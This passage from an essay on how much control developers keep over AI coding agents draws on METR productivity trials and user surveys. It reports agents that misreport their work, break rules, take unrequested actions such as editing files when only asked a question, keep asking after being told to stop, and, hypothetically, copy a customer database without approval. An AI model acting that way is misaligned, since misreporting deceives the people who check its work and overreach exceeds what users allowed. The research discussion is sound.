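In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Stanford researchers surveyed workers in many occupations about what they want from agents. The paper rates tasks on a Human Agency Scale, which measures how much human involvement a task should have. The dominant pattern was an inverted U, with answers concentrated between full automation and full human control. The researchers read this as support for collaboration between people and agents.

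The survey doesn't establish how today's users feel about over-assistance. The answers date from January to May 2025, when agents could do much less alone. The researchers also recruited through Prolific, Upwork and LinkedIn, so people who work or look for work online are probably overrepresented. A worker who said they wanted to be involved in a task may have meant choosing the repair, approving each command or just checking the result.

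### Feeling faster and being faster

Some robot users turned down help that would have made them faster. In a 2025 trial by METR, by contrast, developers used help that made them slower and believed it had made them faster.

In that trial, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had 16 experienced developers complete 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A random draw determined whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the results correspond to these times with it:

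| | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 119 minutes |

This result is now historical and concerns much weaker tools. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time AI saves, because some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

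People's own estimates are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of value. In a separate analysis of seven staff members' sessions with Claude Code, METR (2026) estimated that tasks went 1.5 to 13 times as fast. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real benefit.

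Unrequested work may be one reason why speed and value differ. Suppose the developer would need four hours to repair the export by hand and another six to add the second file format. If the agent does both and the developer spends one hour on the whole job, the work appears to go ten times as fast. But if nobody needs the new format, the useful work went only four times as fast, and the developer spent part of that hour reviewing a format they didn't want.

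The METR trial doesn't show that agent users accept worse performance to keep control, as some robot users did. Its developers were free to avoid AI on any task, and they lost time while using it. Their answers fit better with the explanation that they overrated AI's help, though some may also have found the work less tiring and would have used AI even if they had known the true times. To test the trade-off directly, researchers could show developers their measured times with different amounts of agent independence and then let them choose, much as people tuned the robot arm. A developer who still chose to approve every step, knowing that it was slower, would be giving up speed for control.

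### When people want to hand over more

Many people delegate because they don't want to do the task. The developers who refused to join METR's second experiment weren't asking for more control over their code. One participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Another avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people, but the comments suggest that developers were also reluctant to go back to working without AI.

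For such users, an agent that keeps asking can be as annoying as one that does too much. Tang and colleagues found developers whose agent asked for confirmation again after they had told it to stop. Experienced Claude Code users in Anthropic's data more often let the agent run without approving each action, and they also seem to have found constant approval unnecessary. OpenAI presumably worked on "model laziness" because people don't like getting unfinished work back.

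It is unclear whether users complain more about approval prompts or about lost control, because these studies don't count the two complaints in comparable ways. The answer may also depend on the action. A developer can be tired of approving test runs and still be furious if an agent copies the customer database without approval. The results from OpenHands suggest that stopping to ask prevents a lot of overreach, but nobody in those tests had to answer the requests for hours at a time.

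### Which of the robot users' reasons apply

Distrust of errors is the best-supported explanation for why developers keep control, as it was for robot users. Huang's participants kept control to protect the quality of their software, and developers in Tang's logs pushed back when agents broke rules or misreported their work. If distrust is the main reason, people would probably hand over more control as agents improve. Experienced users use automatic approval more, which is weak evidence for this.

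There is less evidence that unpredictable help bothers developers regardless of its quality. Agents do unexpected things, such as editing files in reply to a question, but these edits may annoy people because they are unexpected or because they are bad. An experiment would have to give developers identical changes with and without warning to separate the two explanations.

Whether people value doing things themselves also seems untested for agents. Huang's participants enjoyed collaborating, which could mean that they like writing some of the code or that they like the results better. Some METR participants dreaded working by hand, which suggests that they don't value it, at least for tasks they find tedious. Bodily independence, the fourth reason, doesn't apply to a developer who only wants an export repaired.

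Developers may also have reason to do some of the work themselves because they will have to understand the code later. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* describes an experiment in which coding agents helped people complete a first task but left them understanding the code less well. When they had to extend the program without the agent, they lost most of their initial advantage. A person can drink from a cup without knowing how the robot's arm moved to fetch it, but the developer may have to repair the export again next month.
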